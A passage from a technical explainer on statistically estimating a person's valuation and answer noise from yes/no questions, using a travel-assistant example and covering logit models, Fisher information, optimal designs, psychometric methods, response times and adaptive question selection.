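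One experiment compared estimating σ from the answers with fixing it at a wrong value, either 1 or 100. With 50 amounts and up to 5,000 answers, the error fell towards zero when σ was estimated and hardly changed when it was fixed. The second result follows from the set-up. The ratio at the top prize should be 1/10, but fixing σ at 1 makes it 1, so the largest error can never fall below 0.9. Fixing σ would have done no harm if the height of the curve had not been fixed too.

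Another experiment used 200 amounts and compared questions that covered every direction with questions that didn't. After 1,000 answers, the largest error averaged 0.154 with full coverage and 0.236 without it. Coverage helped, but the true ratio is never above 0.1, so ignoring the answers and assuming that the person was tossing coins would have given an error of at most 0.1. 1,000 answers are far too few to estimate such a detailed curve for someone this erratic.

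### When the answers are perfectly consistent

Estimating the noise scale can also fail when the person makes no visible errors. Suppose the traveller accepts $32 and $40 and refuses $44 and $52. For any s, the theta that makes these answers most probable is $42, halfway between $40 and $44. The third column of the table shows the probability of these answers at that theta.

| s | β = 1/s | Probability of the answers if theta is $42 | Average over all thetas from $0 to $64 |
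|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.05 | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| $10 | 0.1 | 16.2% | 6.8% |
| $5 | 0.2 | 27.8% | 6.8% |
| $2 | 0.5 | 52.7% | 6.8% |
| $1 | 1 | 77.6% | 6.4% |
| $0.50 | 2 | 96.4% | 6.3% |

The probability of these four answers keeps rising towards 100% as β grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate of β is infinite, the value for someone who never errs. But a traveller with a theta of $41 and an s of $5 would give exactly these four answers 27% of the time.

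In logistic regression, statisticians call this problem separation. Chen and Liu show that it arises whenever some permitted utility curve agrees with all the answers and strictly favours at least one of them. Plain bisection always causes it, so the best fit to the six bisection answers earlier had an s of zero. The opposite failure occurs if, for example, a traveller refuses $10 and accepts $60. No theta then fits the answers better than coin tossing, and the best estimate of β is zero.

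One remedy is to put an upper limit on β, as Chen and Liu do by limiting 1/σ to 100. This keeps the estimate finite, but if the answers are consistent, the estimate will equal the limit. For example, if the assistant requires s to be at least $2, it will estimate s as exactly $2, whatever the true value is.

A Bayesian assistant instead gives both theta and s a prior and averages over theta. After this averaging, with all thetas equally likely, a small s no longer has an advantage (last column of the table). A very consistent person would give these answers only if theta were between about $40 and $44, whereas a noisier person could give them with a much wider range of thetas. If the six values of s in the table start out equally likely, at about 17% each, their posterior probabilities are all between 15% and 18%, so the four answers provide almost no information about s.

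### Two levels of risk aversion, one prediction

Some utility functions change their own scale as the preference parameter changes. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show how this confuses estimates of risk aversion. Their example is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 10% and $1 otherwise. They use a standard utility function for money,

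u(m) = m^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω),

where a higher ω means more risk aversion. (At ω = 1, the logarithm of m takes its place.) The person prefers the gamble if ω is below 0.19 and the certain $5 if it is higher. A more risk-averse person should therefore choose the gamble less often. With logit errors and a noise scale of 1, this is true only up to a point.

| Risk aversion ω | Chance of choosing the gamble |
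|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 24.5% |
| 0.75 | 22.0% |
| 1.15 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

If someone picks the gamble 24.5% of the time, their risk aversion ω could be 0.5 or 1.15. As ω grows, the formula shrinks the utilities of all amounts above $1 towards zero while the noise scale stays the same, so an extremely cautious person's choices look like coin tosses.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of gambles in which people with low risk aversion prefer one and people with high risk aversion prefer the other. It arises with any independent, identically distributed errors, not only logit ones, and also with exponential utility, the other common utility function for risk. For each pair, the chance of taking the riskier gamble rises again once ω passes a certain level, which limits how much risk aversion maximum likelihood can estimate.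 In the example that level is 0.75, but multiplying all the prizes by a large enough number brings it arbitrarily close to 0.19.

Their remedy is a random parameter model, which adds the noise to ω instead of to the utilities. The person then acts on a slightly different ω each time, and the chance of choosing the gamble falls steadily as average risk aversion rises. When they applied both models to an earlier experiment with 253 people, they estimated ω at 0.66 with noise in the utilities and 0.75 with noise in the parameter. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The theory predicts a gap in this direction, but these people's true risk aversion is unknown.

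If one option is better for every value of ω, the random parameter model gives the worse option a probability of zero. A single careless choice of that option would then rule out every ω, just as a wrong answer does in elimination, so in practice the model needs to allow for lapses.

The travel assistant doesn't have to choose between the two models. When theta rises by a dollar, the utility difference theta − x also rises by a dollar, so adding noise to theta is the same as adding it to the utility difference.

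### Calibrating on a known reward

If a researcher knows what someone is trying to achieve, the only unknown is how consistently they pursue it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use this to estimate β. They give a person a reward function to follow, such as points for each colour of square on a grid, and ask which of two routes is better. They then choose the β that makes the person's answers most probable. Keeping this β fixed, they ask about a reward function that hasn't been given to the system.

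In the simulations, 20 answers about four known reward functions were enough to calibrate β. When simulated people made many mistakes, the calibrated β led to much better estimates of the unknown reward than the usual β = 1, and did about as well as the true β.

A study of seven people also tested the method. Each person compared routes and also demonstrated them using deliberately slippery controls. Calibration improved what the system learned from the demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from the comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The study is too small to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

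The method assumes that people can adopt someone else's goal, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and that they will make errors at the same rate as when they pursue their own. The travel assistant could ask, "Suppose an hour is worth $30 to you; would you pay $25?", but answering requires only arithmetic, not a judgement about what one's time is worth. People would probably make fewer errors on it, so the assistant would overestimate β.

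As in Nowak's search, understating the noise is more dangerous than overstating it. Suppose the traveller with a theta of $41 accepts $48 by mistake. If the assistant assumes an s of $5, it gives this answer a probability of 20% at the true theta. The probability falls to 3% with an assumed s of $2, and to 0.1% with $1. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing β low when in doubt.

They also argue that guessing too low a β does no harm if the person never errs, because the true reward is still a maximum likelihood estimate. But it isn't always one. After a single yes to $32, the logit likelihood rises with theta for any positive β, so the maximum likelihood estimate is $64 even if the true value is $41. Further answers correct this, but the assistant learns less from each of them if its β is too low.

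### Response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that, without assumptions about the noise, a person's choices reveal no preferences, even if the person picks one option most of the time. They replace these assumptions with data on response times, because a slow answer suggests that the person found the options hard to tell apart.

In their example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20. The person's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, and they take the gamble only 40% of the time. But when they like the gamble, they like it a lot, so its average utility is slightly higher than that of the certain payment. A researcher who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the certain payment. That conclusion is wrong if a preference is defined by average utility, as it is in the example, but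 right if it is defined by what the person usually wants.

Response times can show whether this kind of asymmetry is present. Suppose a traveller is asked about $35 many times and says yes with probability p, which is above one half. Let F_yes(t) be the share of yeses that take at most t seconds, and F_no(t) the same share for noes. The traveller's average utility favours yes if

F_no(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F_yes(t) for every t.

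If 60% of the answers are yes, p/(1 − p) is 1.5. If 30% of the noes come within two seconds, then at least 20% of the yeses (30% divided by 1.5) must do so too, and the same rule applies at every other time. Many very fast noes would break this rule, because they suggest that the person sometimes dislikes the deal intensely.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose the person chooses option A over option B 80% of the time, and let v be the average utility difference between them. By symmetry, the difference exceeds 2v as often as it falls below zero, which is 20% of the time. The choices where it exceeds 2v are the fastest quarter of the choices of A, since 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the 25th percentile of the response times for A corresponds to a utility difference of exactly 2v. If the corresponding percentile for A against a third option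 C is shorter, A beats C by more than it beats B, so the person prefers B to C, even though nobody has asked them to compare the two.

All this assumes that larger utility differences produce faster answers. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer don't need to know the exact relationship, and their main rule still works when unrelated delays make the times noisier. But impulsive answers can be fast without reflecting a strong preference. Response times also don't show how much a person cares in absolute terms. If every utility and error were doubled, and it took twice the utility difference to produce the same speed, the answers and times would stay the same.

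The rule also requires the full distribution of response times for a question, so the person must answer it many times. Surveys can draw on many respondents instead, and *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to infer the preferences of groups.

For one person and a few dozen questions, a more specific model is more practical. In a drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence builds up at random around a steady drift until it reaches one of two barriers, each a distance h from the starting point. The drift, d, is larger when the preference is stronger. If the random part has a variance of 1 per second, then

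P(preferred option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2·d·h)) and average time = (h/d)·tanh(d·h).

The choices depend only on d·h, the product of the drift and the barrier distance. Someone with a strong preference who decides hastily can therefore make the same choices as someone with half the drift and twice the barrier distance. But the second person takes four times as long on average, so response times distinguish them. The unit is again set by convention, here by fixing the variance at 1.

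*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model of this type to learn from choices and times together, and its method is designed to keep small errors in the timing model from biasing the estimated preferences. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) instead models each time as a draw from a distribution, such as a gamma, that depends on the difference in value between the options. Both methods need the recorded time to reflect the decision itself. If the traveller puts the phone down to board a train halfway through a question, a model that doesn't allow for interruptions will treat an easy choice as a close one. Even so, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times often correlate with utility differences estimated from choices alone, which supports using response times.

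## How precise can the estimates be after a few dozen questions?

Theta and the noise scale s are both identified, so enough answers would determine them precisely. But few travellers will answer more than a few dozen questions. We can use Fisher information, which measures how much information an answer provides about an unknown quantity, to calculate how large an error to expect after that many.

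### What one answer tells about theta

An answer is informative about theta if a slightly different theta would have made it noticeably more or less likely. To put a number on this, take the logarithm of the answer's probability, find its slope with respect to theta, square the slope, and average over the two possible answers. In the logit model, the slope is (1 − P)/s after a yes and −P/s after a no, where P is the chance of a yes. The Fisher information of one question is therefore

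P·((1 − P)/s)² + (1 − P)·(P/s)² = P(1 − P)/s².

The product P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, which happens when the price equals theta. It is then 1/4. Information adds up over questions, so n questions provide at most n/(4s²). According to the Cramér–Rao limit, a standard theorem in statistics, the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than one divided by the total information. Taking the square root gives

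standard error of theta ≥ 2s/√n.

With an s of $5, the lower limit on the standard error is $2 after 25 questions and $1 after 100. Choosing the questions adaptively can't reduce this limit, because no question at any stage provides more than 1/(4s²) of Fisher information.

The best question is one the person is equally likely to answer yes or no, because the chance of a yes is then most sensitive to theta. If theta rises by $1, that chance rises by five percentage points at a price equal to theta, but by only about a third of a point at a price $20 away. The price doesn't need to match theta exactly. A question $5 away still provides 79% of the maximum information, and one $10 away provides 42%.

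With a standard error of $1, the estimate is within $1 of theta only about two-thirds of the time. The assistant needs about 384 questions to be that close 95% of the time. That is almost three times the minimum of 133 calculated earlier for only two possible values of theta.

### Learning the noise level

The same steps give the information about the consistency parameter β = 1/s:

(theta − x)²·P(1 − P).

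Questions where the price x equals theta are the best for learning theta, but they provide no information about the noise, because the person then says yes half the time no matter how consistent they are.

Even an assistant that only needs to estimate theta must know something about s to judge how precise its estimate is. After 25 questions at theta, the standard error is $2 if s is $5 and $4 if s is $10.

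The size of an error in β is easiest to judge as a percentage. Let z be the distance between the price and theta, measured in noise scales. The information about the relative error is then

z²·P(1 − P).

Asking questions farther from theta increases z² but makes the answers more predictable, which reduces P(1 − P). The product of the two is largest where z·tanh(z/2) = 2, at a z of about 2.4. Each question then provides 0.439 units of information, so after n questions the relative standard error of β, and of s, is at least about 1.5/√n. Reducing the error to 10% takes at least about 230 questions.

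For a traveller with a theta of $41 and an s of $5, these questions are at $29 and $53. The traveller answers them wrongly 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.9% if s were $6. The assistant is in effect estimating s by counting these mistakes. It can expect only two in 25 questions, and it needs about 19 to estimate s to within 10%.

The questions should be split evenly between the two sides. If all the questions were at $29, a low error rate could mean either a small s or a high theta. With an even split, s and theta affect the answers differently, and the errors in their estimates are uncorrelated.

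In dollars, the noise level s is easier to learn than theta. Estimating s to within 50 cents takes about 230 questions, while estimating theta that precisely takes 400. The noise level seems harder to learn because a 50-cent error is 10% of s but only about 1% of theta.

### Asking about both

To learn both theta and the noise scale, an assistant can use a D-optimal design, which minimises their joint region of uncertainty. With questions split evenly around theta, this means maximising the product of the two kinds of information, or z²·(P(1 − P))², which peaks where z·tanh(z/2) = 1. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives the solution as 1.5434 noise scales on either side of theta, where the chances of a yes are 82.4% and 17.6%. For the traveller, the two prices are about $33.30 and $48.70.

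The standard error of theta is then about 2.6s/√n, and the relative error of s is about 1.7/√n. The table compares the three designs for s = $5. The first design has no column for s because it provides no information about s.

| Questions | All at theta: error in theta | $12 either side: error in theta | $12 either side: error in s | $7.70 either side: error in theta | $7.70 either side: error in s |
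|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.16 | $5.72 | 48% | $4.15 | 54% |
| 25 | $2.00 | $3.62 | 30% | $2.63 | 34% |
| 50 | $1.41 | $2.56 | 21% | $1.86 | 24% |
| 100 | $1.00 | $1.81 | 15% | $1.31 | 17% |
| 300 | $0.58 | $1.05 | 8.7% | $0.76 | 9.8% |

The compromise loses little precision in s, and its error in theta is 31% larger than the minimum. But an error of 34% in s is still large. After 25 questions, a 95% interval for s would run from about $2.60 to $9.70, so the assistant could tell a careful traveller from a very erratic one but could make few finer distinctions.

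Other definitions of the best design also lead to two prices. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) reviews results for several criteria and finds that the optimal designs for logit and probit models use two symmetric points. Two prices are still enough when the assistant can't ask on both sides of theta, for example because every available upgrade costs more than $45. One of them can then be the price closest to theta, in this case $45.

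### Why real questionnaires do worse

The assistant would have to know theta and s already to place the questions this well. Atkinson and Woods calculate how much efficiency a design loses when it assumes the wrong slope, which here means the wrong s. If the assistant assumes an s twice as large as the true one, the design is 58% efficient, so the assistant needs about 1.7 times as many questions for the same precision. If it assumes half the true value, the efficiency is 75%.

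A large overestimate of s requires many more extra questions than an equally large underestimate. Suppose s is $2.50 but the assistant assumes $10. It asks about prices $15.40 from theta, where the person errs only 0.2% of the time, and needs over 17 times as many questions as it would with the correct s. If it assumes $2.50 when s is $10, it needs only 2.4 times as many. An assistant that is unsure of s should therefore start with prices fairly close to its estimate of theta.

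The formulas are also large-sample approximations. In a short questionnaire, the person may make no mistakes at one of the two prices, and the maximum likelihood estimate of β is then infinite. The next table shows how often the answers give no finite estimate, even when the assistant places its questions perfectly.

| Questions | $7.70 either side | $12 either side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 88% |
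| 25 | 17% | 56% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 21% |

With 25 questions, the design that is best in theory for learning β fails more than half the time, because it relies on mistakes that often don't happen. The compromise is the better choice for a few dozen questions, even if the only goal is to estimate the noise.

A third problem is that the logit model may be wrong. Suppose the person answers 10% of the questions at random. At $12 from theta, the error rate rises from 8.3% to 12.5%, and an assistant that ignores these lapses will estimate s at about $6.20 instead of $5. An assistant that knows the lapse rate can correct the estimate, but it needs about 370 questions instead of 230 to estimate s to within 10%. The best prices to ask about also move closer to theta, to just under $10 away. Lisi's *Adaptive maximum-likelihood estimation of psychometric slope* shows the same shift for the probit model.

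The assistant can't detect such a problem from only two prices, because some logistic curve passes through almost any two acceptance rates and the fit looks perfect whether or not the model is right. Atkinson and Woods point out that designs with the smallest possible number of different questions leave no way to check the model. Adding a few questions at other prices makes the estimates somewhat less precise but lets the assistant check the model.

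### Thresholds and slopes in perception research

Perception researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. For example, they might play tones of different loudness and ask whether a person hears each one. The probability of a yes rises with loudness along an S-shaped curve called the psychometric function. Its threshold and slope correspond to theta and β.

The traditional method presents each stimulus on a fixed list equally often. *A reliable and efficient adaptive Bayesian method*, a study of how people sense the position of their legs, cites a textbook by Kingdom and Prins suggesting that the traditional method can take up to 400 trials to estimate both parameters accurately.

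Kontsevich and Tyler published an adaptive alternative in 1999, now known as the Psi method. It keeps a joint posterior over threshold and slope, and after each answer it picks the stimulus expected to provide the most information about both. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* (Tanner, 2005) introduced a faster method of this kind that was at least as efficient. It located the threshold to within 2 decibels after about 30 trials, but took about 500 to estimate the slope with comparable accuracy.

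Two decibels is a factor of about 1.26 in amplitude, or an error of roughly 23% on a logarithmic scale. By the formulas above, estimating a slope that precisely should take only about 40 to 55 ideally placed yes/no questions. The task may explain part of the gap. Many perception experiments use forced choice, in which the person says, for example, which of two intervals contained the tone. Someone who hears nothing is still right half the time, so even the best-placed answer gives only about half as much information about the slope. Finding the right stimuli also takes extra trials.

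Choosing questions adaptively clearly improves threshold estimates. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* tested several methods with 60 to 120 trials. With 120 trials, a variant called Psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as a fixed list and 1.6 times as precise as the original Psi method. The Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* explains that this variant, which Prins introduced in 2013, lets the researcher choose which parameters matter. It uses trials to estimate the others, such as the lapse rate, only if that improves the estimates of the ones that matter.

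The comparison also included participants who answered at random, so they had no threshold to find. Depending on the number of trials, the fixed list still produced a measurable threshold in 56 to 63% of these cases, and psi-grid, a variant of the Psi method, did so in 21 to 33%. A travel assistant could likewise produce a reasonable-looking theta for someone who answered without reading the questions.

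Simulations may also make the Psi method look better than it is. It usually performs best at estimating slopes, but *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* cautions that the simulated people often follow exactly the curve the method assumes, though real people may not.

### Why adaptive questions make people look too consistent

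Slopes estimated from adaptive questions tend to be too steep, which makes people look more consistent than they are. Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992) measured this bias in *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*, using simulated people in forced-choice tasks. They used a staircase, which makes the task harder after two or three correct answers in a row and easier after a mistake. For each combination of task, slope and length, they simulated 1,000 staircases and fitted a curve to the answers.

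The estimated slopes were too high in every condition with 50 or 100 trials, and mostly accurate from 200 trials on. The correction formula that Leek and colleagues fitted to their results implies that, with two alternatives and a target of 71% correct, a true slope of 1 would be estimated at about 1.45 after 50 trials, 1.26 after 100 and 1.13 after 200. The bias was smaller with four alternatives. Very steep curves were also hard to tell apart after 50 trials, because a wide range of true slopes led to similar estimates.

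Some of the shorter staircases gave infinite slope estimates. Leek and colleagues discarded these and simulated replacements, as an experimenter might collect more data. A researcher who kept every result would therefore see an even larger bias.

Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, show that the likelihood is the same as for a fixed questionnaire, so the bias doesn't come from using the wrong likelihood. Once the earlier prices and answers are known, the rule for choosing the next price doesn't depend on theta or β, so it drops out of the likelihood. With enough answers, the estimates are as good as the usual theory predicts.

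In a short questionnaire, however, the first answers affect which questions the assistant repeats. Suppose the traveller accepts $34 80% of the time. If they accept it, the assistant moves to higher prices and doesn't come back. If they refuse, it tries a lower price, gets a yes, and soon returns to $34. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it returns exactly once after a refusal and never after a yes. There are three possible records for $34:

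- One yes, with probability 80%. The observed acceptance rate is 100%.
- A no and then a yes, with probability 16%. The rate is 50%.
- Two noes, with probability 4%. The rate is 0%.

The average observed rate is 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 88%, although the true rate is 80%. The average is too high because only a no is followed by a second answer, which can partly offset it.

Kristensen and colleagues give a general formula for the bias in the observed rate at any price:

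bias = −Cov(T, r) / E(T),

where T is the number of times the assistant asks about that price, r is the observed acceptance rate, Cov is their covariance and E(T) is the average of T. In the example, the covariance is −0.096 and the average number of questions is 1.2, which gives the bias of 8 percentage points.

Above theta, the same process in reverse makes the acceptance rate look too low. Both distortions make the fitted curve steeper, but they roughly cancel out in the middle of the curve, so the estimate of theta is much less affected. Kristensen and colleagues note that Kaernbach found the same bias in 2001 with other adaptive rules, including ones that take smaller steps as the search goes on.

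They also ran simulations with 25 to 100 people who each answered 25 to 100 questions. The staircase gave a larger bias and a larger overall error in the slope than a fixed design did. When everyone had the same curve, the staircase was slightly better at finding the point where half the answers are correct. But all their stimuli had success rates between about 56 and 86% for an average person, so the stimuli covered only the upper half of the curve. The results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias when the questions lie on both sides of theta.

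If the travel assistant overestimates the slope, it will be too confident in its estimate of theta. If its estimate of β were 1.45 times the true value, as in the 50-trial staircases, its estimate of s would be 31% too low. Since the standard error of theta is proportional to s, its reported interval would also be 31% too narrow.

### Several weights at once

Most trips involve more than one unknown. Suppose an offer gets the traveller in h hours earlier, removes k changes of plane and costs x dollars more. Its utility is h·theta + k·c − x, where c is the value of avoiding a change. One answer now provides a matrix of information:

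P(1 − P)/s² × [h², hk; hk, k²].

The diagonal entries, h² and k², measure how much information the answer gives about theta and c separately. The other two entries measure how much the answer mixes their effects. The assistant adds the matrices for all the questions and inverts the total. The diagonal of the inverse contains the smallest possible variances for the estimates of theta and c. Stanford's chapter uses the same kind of sum for any number of weights, with the noise scale set to one.

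If the assistant asks 100 questions and divides them equally between theta and c, each estimate has a standard error of at least $1.41. In general, learning m values one at a time from n questions gives each a standard error of 2s·√(m/n). With six values and 50 questions, the error is about $3.50.

Combining features in one question can be more efficient. The assistant could ask 100 questions about arriving an hour earlier, 50 with one fewer change and 50 with one more. The off-diagonal entries of the information matrix then cancel, and every answer informs both estimates. With prices at the indifference points, theta + c and theta − c, both standard errors fall to $1. But this works only if people don't make more errors when two features change at once.

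Precision depends on the balance between the two kinds of offer. If 90 of the 100 questions offered an earlier arrival with an extra change, the answers would mostly measure the difference between theta and c, and the standard error of each would rise to $1.67.

Under this formula, questions about larger differences are also more informative. Offering to get the traveller there two hours earlier instead of one quadruples the information about theta and halves its standard error, as long as s stays at $5. Atkinson and Woods note that, with two or more features, the choice can remain 50/50 however extreme the options are, because a large advantage in one feature can offset a large disadvantage in another. The model therefore sets no upper limit on the information in an answer, so the researcher has to limit the range of options. For the traveller, a sensible limit is the range over which each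 extra hour is worth about the same and the noise doesn't grow.

A D-optimal design needs at least p different questions to estimate p parameters, and if p are enough, it uses each one equally often. *Locally D-optimal Designs for a Wider Class of Non-linear Models* (2018) includes examples for the logit model with k features and a constant term in which k + 1 different questions are enough. As a rule of thumb, Atkinson and Woods suggest keeping the chance of choosing either option between 15 and 85%.

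### What a prior adds

The Cramér–Rao limit applies only to unbiased estimates. A Bayesian assistant can have a smaller typical error because it also uses a prior, but the prior pulls estimates for unusual people towards the average.

It's possible to express a prior as a number of questions. A normal prior for theta with a standard deviation of τ provides 1/τ² units of information, and a question at theta provides 1/(4s²). The prior is therefore worth

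4s²/τ² questions.

If s is $5, a prior with a standard deviation of $10 carries as much information as one question, and a prior with a standard deviation of $2 carries as much as 25. Stanford's chapter uses a prior standard deviation of 1 for every weight. That prior carries as much information as four questions per weight if each question's two options differ by one unit in one feature and are equally attractive.

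Suppose the assistant uses the prior worth 25 questions and then asks 25 questions. It reports a standard error of about $1.40 instead of $2, but its estimate is halfway between the prior average and the value the answers alone would give. If a traveller's theta is $10 above the average, the estimate will be about $5 too low, and theta will be far outside the reported 95% interval of roughly ±$2.80.

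Priors for the noise level often help more, because each answer provides so little information about it. Suppose the assistant's prior for s is centred on $5 and puts 95% of people between about $3 and $8. This prior has a standard deviation of 0.25 in the logarithm of s and provides as much information about s as roughly 46 answers at the compromise prices. After 25 questions, the assistant reports an error of about 20% in s, while the answers alone would leave an error of 34%.

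Suppose this prior is too confident and the traveller's s is actually $10. After typical answers to 25 questions at $33.30 and $48.70, the assistant estimates s at about $6, with a 95% interval of roughly $4 to $9. The interval looks reasonably precise but excludes the true value. If all the questions had been at theta, the interval for s would have been about as wide as the prior's, even after 300 answers.

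When the prior and posterior are both roughly normal, the posterior variance divided by the prior variance is the share of the information that comes from the prior. In the example where the error in s fell from 25% to 20%, the share is about 0.65, so almost two thirds of the information was there before the first question. Another check is to recompute the posterior with a wider prior. If the interval becomes much wider, it was narrow mainly because of the original prior.

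Fixing s at a single value is the most extreme prior, since no number of answers can change it. Perception researchers often fix the spread of the curve, which corresponds to s, because estimating it takes many more trials. Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) warn in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* that a wrong value can bias the threshold. They found that the spread varied widely between people in tests of depth perception, and they simulated the effect of different fixed values. They recommend a value between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the population, which assumes somewhat noisier answers than the typical person gives. With a well-chosen value, fixing the spread generally gave more accurate and precise thresholds than five alternatives, including versions of the Psi method.

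## Which question should be asked next?

The best prices in the previous section depend on theta, which the assistant doesn't know. It has to choose from what the answers so far suggest. Suppose its posterior for theta is a normal distribution centred on $41 with a standard deviation of $8. Its posterior for c, the price of avoiding a change of planes, is centred on $20 with a standard deviation of $2. The noise scale s is $5, and the assistant has two candidate questions:

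- Would you pay $49 to arrive an hour earlier?
- Would you pay $20 to avoid a change of planes?

### Three ways to score a question

The simplest rule is to ask the question that splits the posterior most evenly, so that a yes and a no are about equally likely. Averaged over the posterior, the chance of a yes is 25% for the first question and 50% for the second. The rule therefore selects the second question, about the change of planes.

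That turns out to be a bad choice. A better score is the expected information gain, also called the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. It is the average amount by which the answer will reduce the entropy of the posterior, and there is a convenient way to calculate it:

information gain = H(average chance of a yes) − average of H(chance of a yes),

where H is the binary entropy and both averages run over the posterior. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the assistant already knew theta and c.

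For the change of planes, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.97, a gain of only 0.03 bits. The assistant already knows c to within a few dollars, and the person's noise is larger than that, so even knowing c exactly would hardly help predict the answer. For the hour at $49, the terms are 0.81 and 0.60, a gain of 0.21 bits.

A question can be a toss-up because the assistant is unsure about the person's preferences or because the person is close to indifferent. Only the first reason makes it worth asking, but the even-split rule treats both cases the same. If people erred at the same rate on every question, the second term would be constant, and the most even split would also be the most informative. This is why bisecting the probability worked so well under constant noise.

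The third score is the D-error, which measures how large the region of uncertainty will be on average after the answer. With a normal posterior, equally plausible pairs of theta and c lie on an ellipse whose area is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the covariance matrix. Here theta and c are independent, so the square root is the product of their standard deviations, 8 × 2 = 16.

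| Question | Chance of a yes | Information gain | Expected D-error (now 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour earlier for $49 | 25% | 0.21 bits | 13.9 |
| One change fewer for $20 | 50% | 0.03 bits | 15.7 |
| An hour earlier for $41 | 50% | 0.26 bits | 13.4 |

The third row shows that balance still helps when the assistant can set the price freely. But a lopsided question about something uncertain is much better than a balanced question about something the assistant already knows.

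### The ellipsoidal method

Scoring three questions is easy, but a product with a dozen features allows millions of comparisons. In *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Sauré and Vielma found a way to search these comparisons quickly while allowing for logit errors in the answers.

After each answer, the exact posterior is slightly skewed, so the method replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. If the traveller accepts $49, the estimate of theta rises from $41 to $47.90 and its standard deviation falls from $8 to $6.60. If the traveller refuses, the estimate falls to $38.70 and the standard deviation to $7.10. Each answer gives information only about the one combination of weights that the question tests, so the update requires only a one-dimensional integral, however many features there are.

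To choose a question, the program needs just two numbers: the expected utility difference between the options, m, and the standard deviation of that difference, v, both measured in noise scales. A good approximation is that the answer multiplies the determinant by

1 / (1 + v² / (2 + 2·cosh m)).

The function cosh m equals 1 when m is zero and grows as the options become less balanced. The best questions therefore have a small m and a large v. The polyhedral method has the same two goals, cutting through the centre and across the longest axis, but the formula also gives the right tradeoff between them. For the questions in the table, it predicts that the ellipse will shrink by 14%, 2% and 22%. The exact figures are 13%, 2% and 16%, so the formula ranks the questions correctly. In Sauré and Vielma's experiments, the approximation performed almost identically to the exact calculation.

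With 12 yes/no features, the simulation had 4,096 possible products and over eight million pairs. Integer programming found a near-optimal pair in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

Sauré and Vielma compared their method with the polyhedral method, its mixture version, and the method of Bertsimas and O'Hair that caps the number of wrong answers. They simulated four groups of 100 people. In two groups, the average weight was half the noise scale, so an average person comparing products that differ in one feature would choose the worse one 38% of the time. In the other two, the rate was 18%. The table shows how many new choices each method predicted correctly after 16 questions in the groups with varied preferences.

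| Questions chosen by | Frequent errors, method's own estimate | Frequent errors, Bayesian estimate | Rarer errors, method's own estimate | Rarer errors, Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal method | 82% | 82% | 87% | 87% |
| Polyhedral method | 74% | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| Mixture | 76% | 77% | 83% | 83% |
| Cap on wrong answers | 66% | 75% | 76% | 82% |

The lead over the polyhedral method is eight points when errors are frequent and three when they are rarer. Six of the eight points remain in the Bayesian columns, where the same full Bayesian calculation was used on all the answers, so that difference comes from the questions. In the simulations by Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, the choice of questions mattered much less than the analysis, but they used only four features. With twelve, there are more ways to choose an uninformative question.

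When answer errors were frequent and preferences were similar, the mixture's own estimates got worse with more questions. Their typical error rose from 0.91 of an average weight after four questions to 1.00 after 16, while the ellipsoidal method's fell from 0.84 to 0.67.

The ellipsoidal method had an advantage because it was given the correct noise scale and population average. When Sauré and Vielma shifted the true average away from the assumed one, it still outperformed the others after 16 questions. But with hierarchical Bayes estimates, the polyhedral and mixture methods gave smaller errors after four and eight questions. An assistant with a poor prior and a short questionnaire may gain little from the more sophisticated ellipsoidal method.

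### Pairs that are too similar or too different

Like Fisher information, the ellipsoidal method's formula favours large differences between the options, because it assumes that the noise stays the same size however much the options differ. But people may find it hard to compare options that have little in common.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build this into the model of the answers. They assume that a person has an ideal option and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If options A and B are at distances a and b from the ideal, the chance of choosing A is

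F((b² − a²) / (σ₀·√(a⁴ + b⁴))),

where F can be the logistic function and σ₀ sets the noise level. The error in judging an option grows with its squared distance from the ideal, which is why the distances also appear in the denominator.

Suppose a traveller's ideal departure time is 10:00 and σ₀ is 0.5. Given a choice between 9:00 and 12:00, they choose 9:00 81% of the time. Between 20:00 and 22:00, they choose 20:00 only 62% of the time, even though the utilities are much further apart, because both flights are so unsuitable that the comparison means little to them. A model with constant noise that matched the 81% on the first question would predict almost no errors on the second.

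Their method, Info-Synth, designs a pair of options in three steps:

1. Put the midpoint between the options at the current estimate of the ideal, so that both answers are equally likely.
2. Separate the options along the direction in which the ideal is most uncertain.
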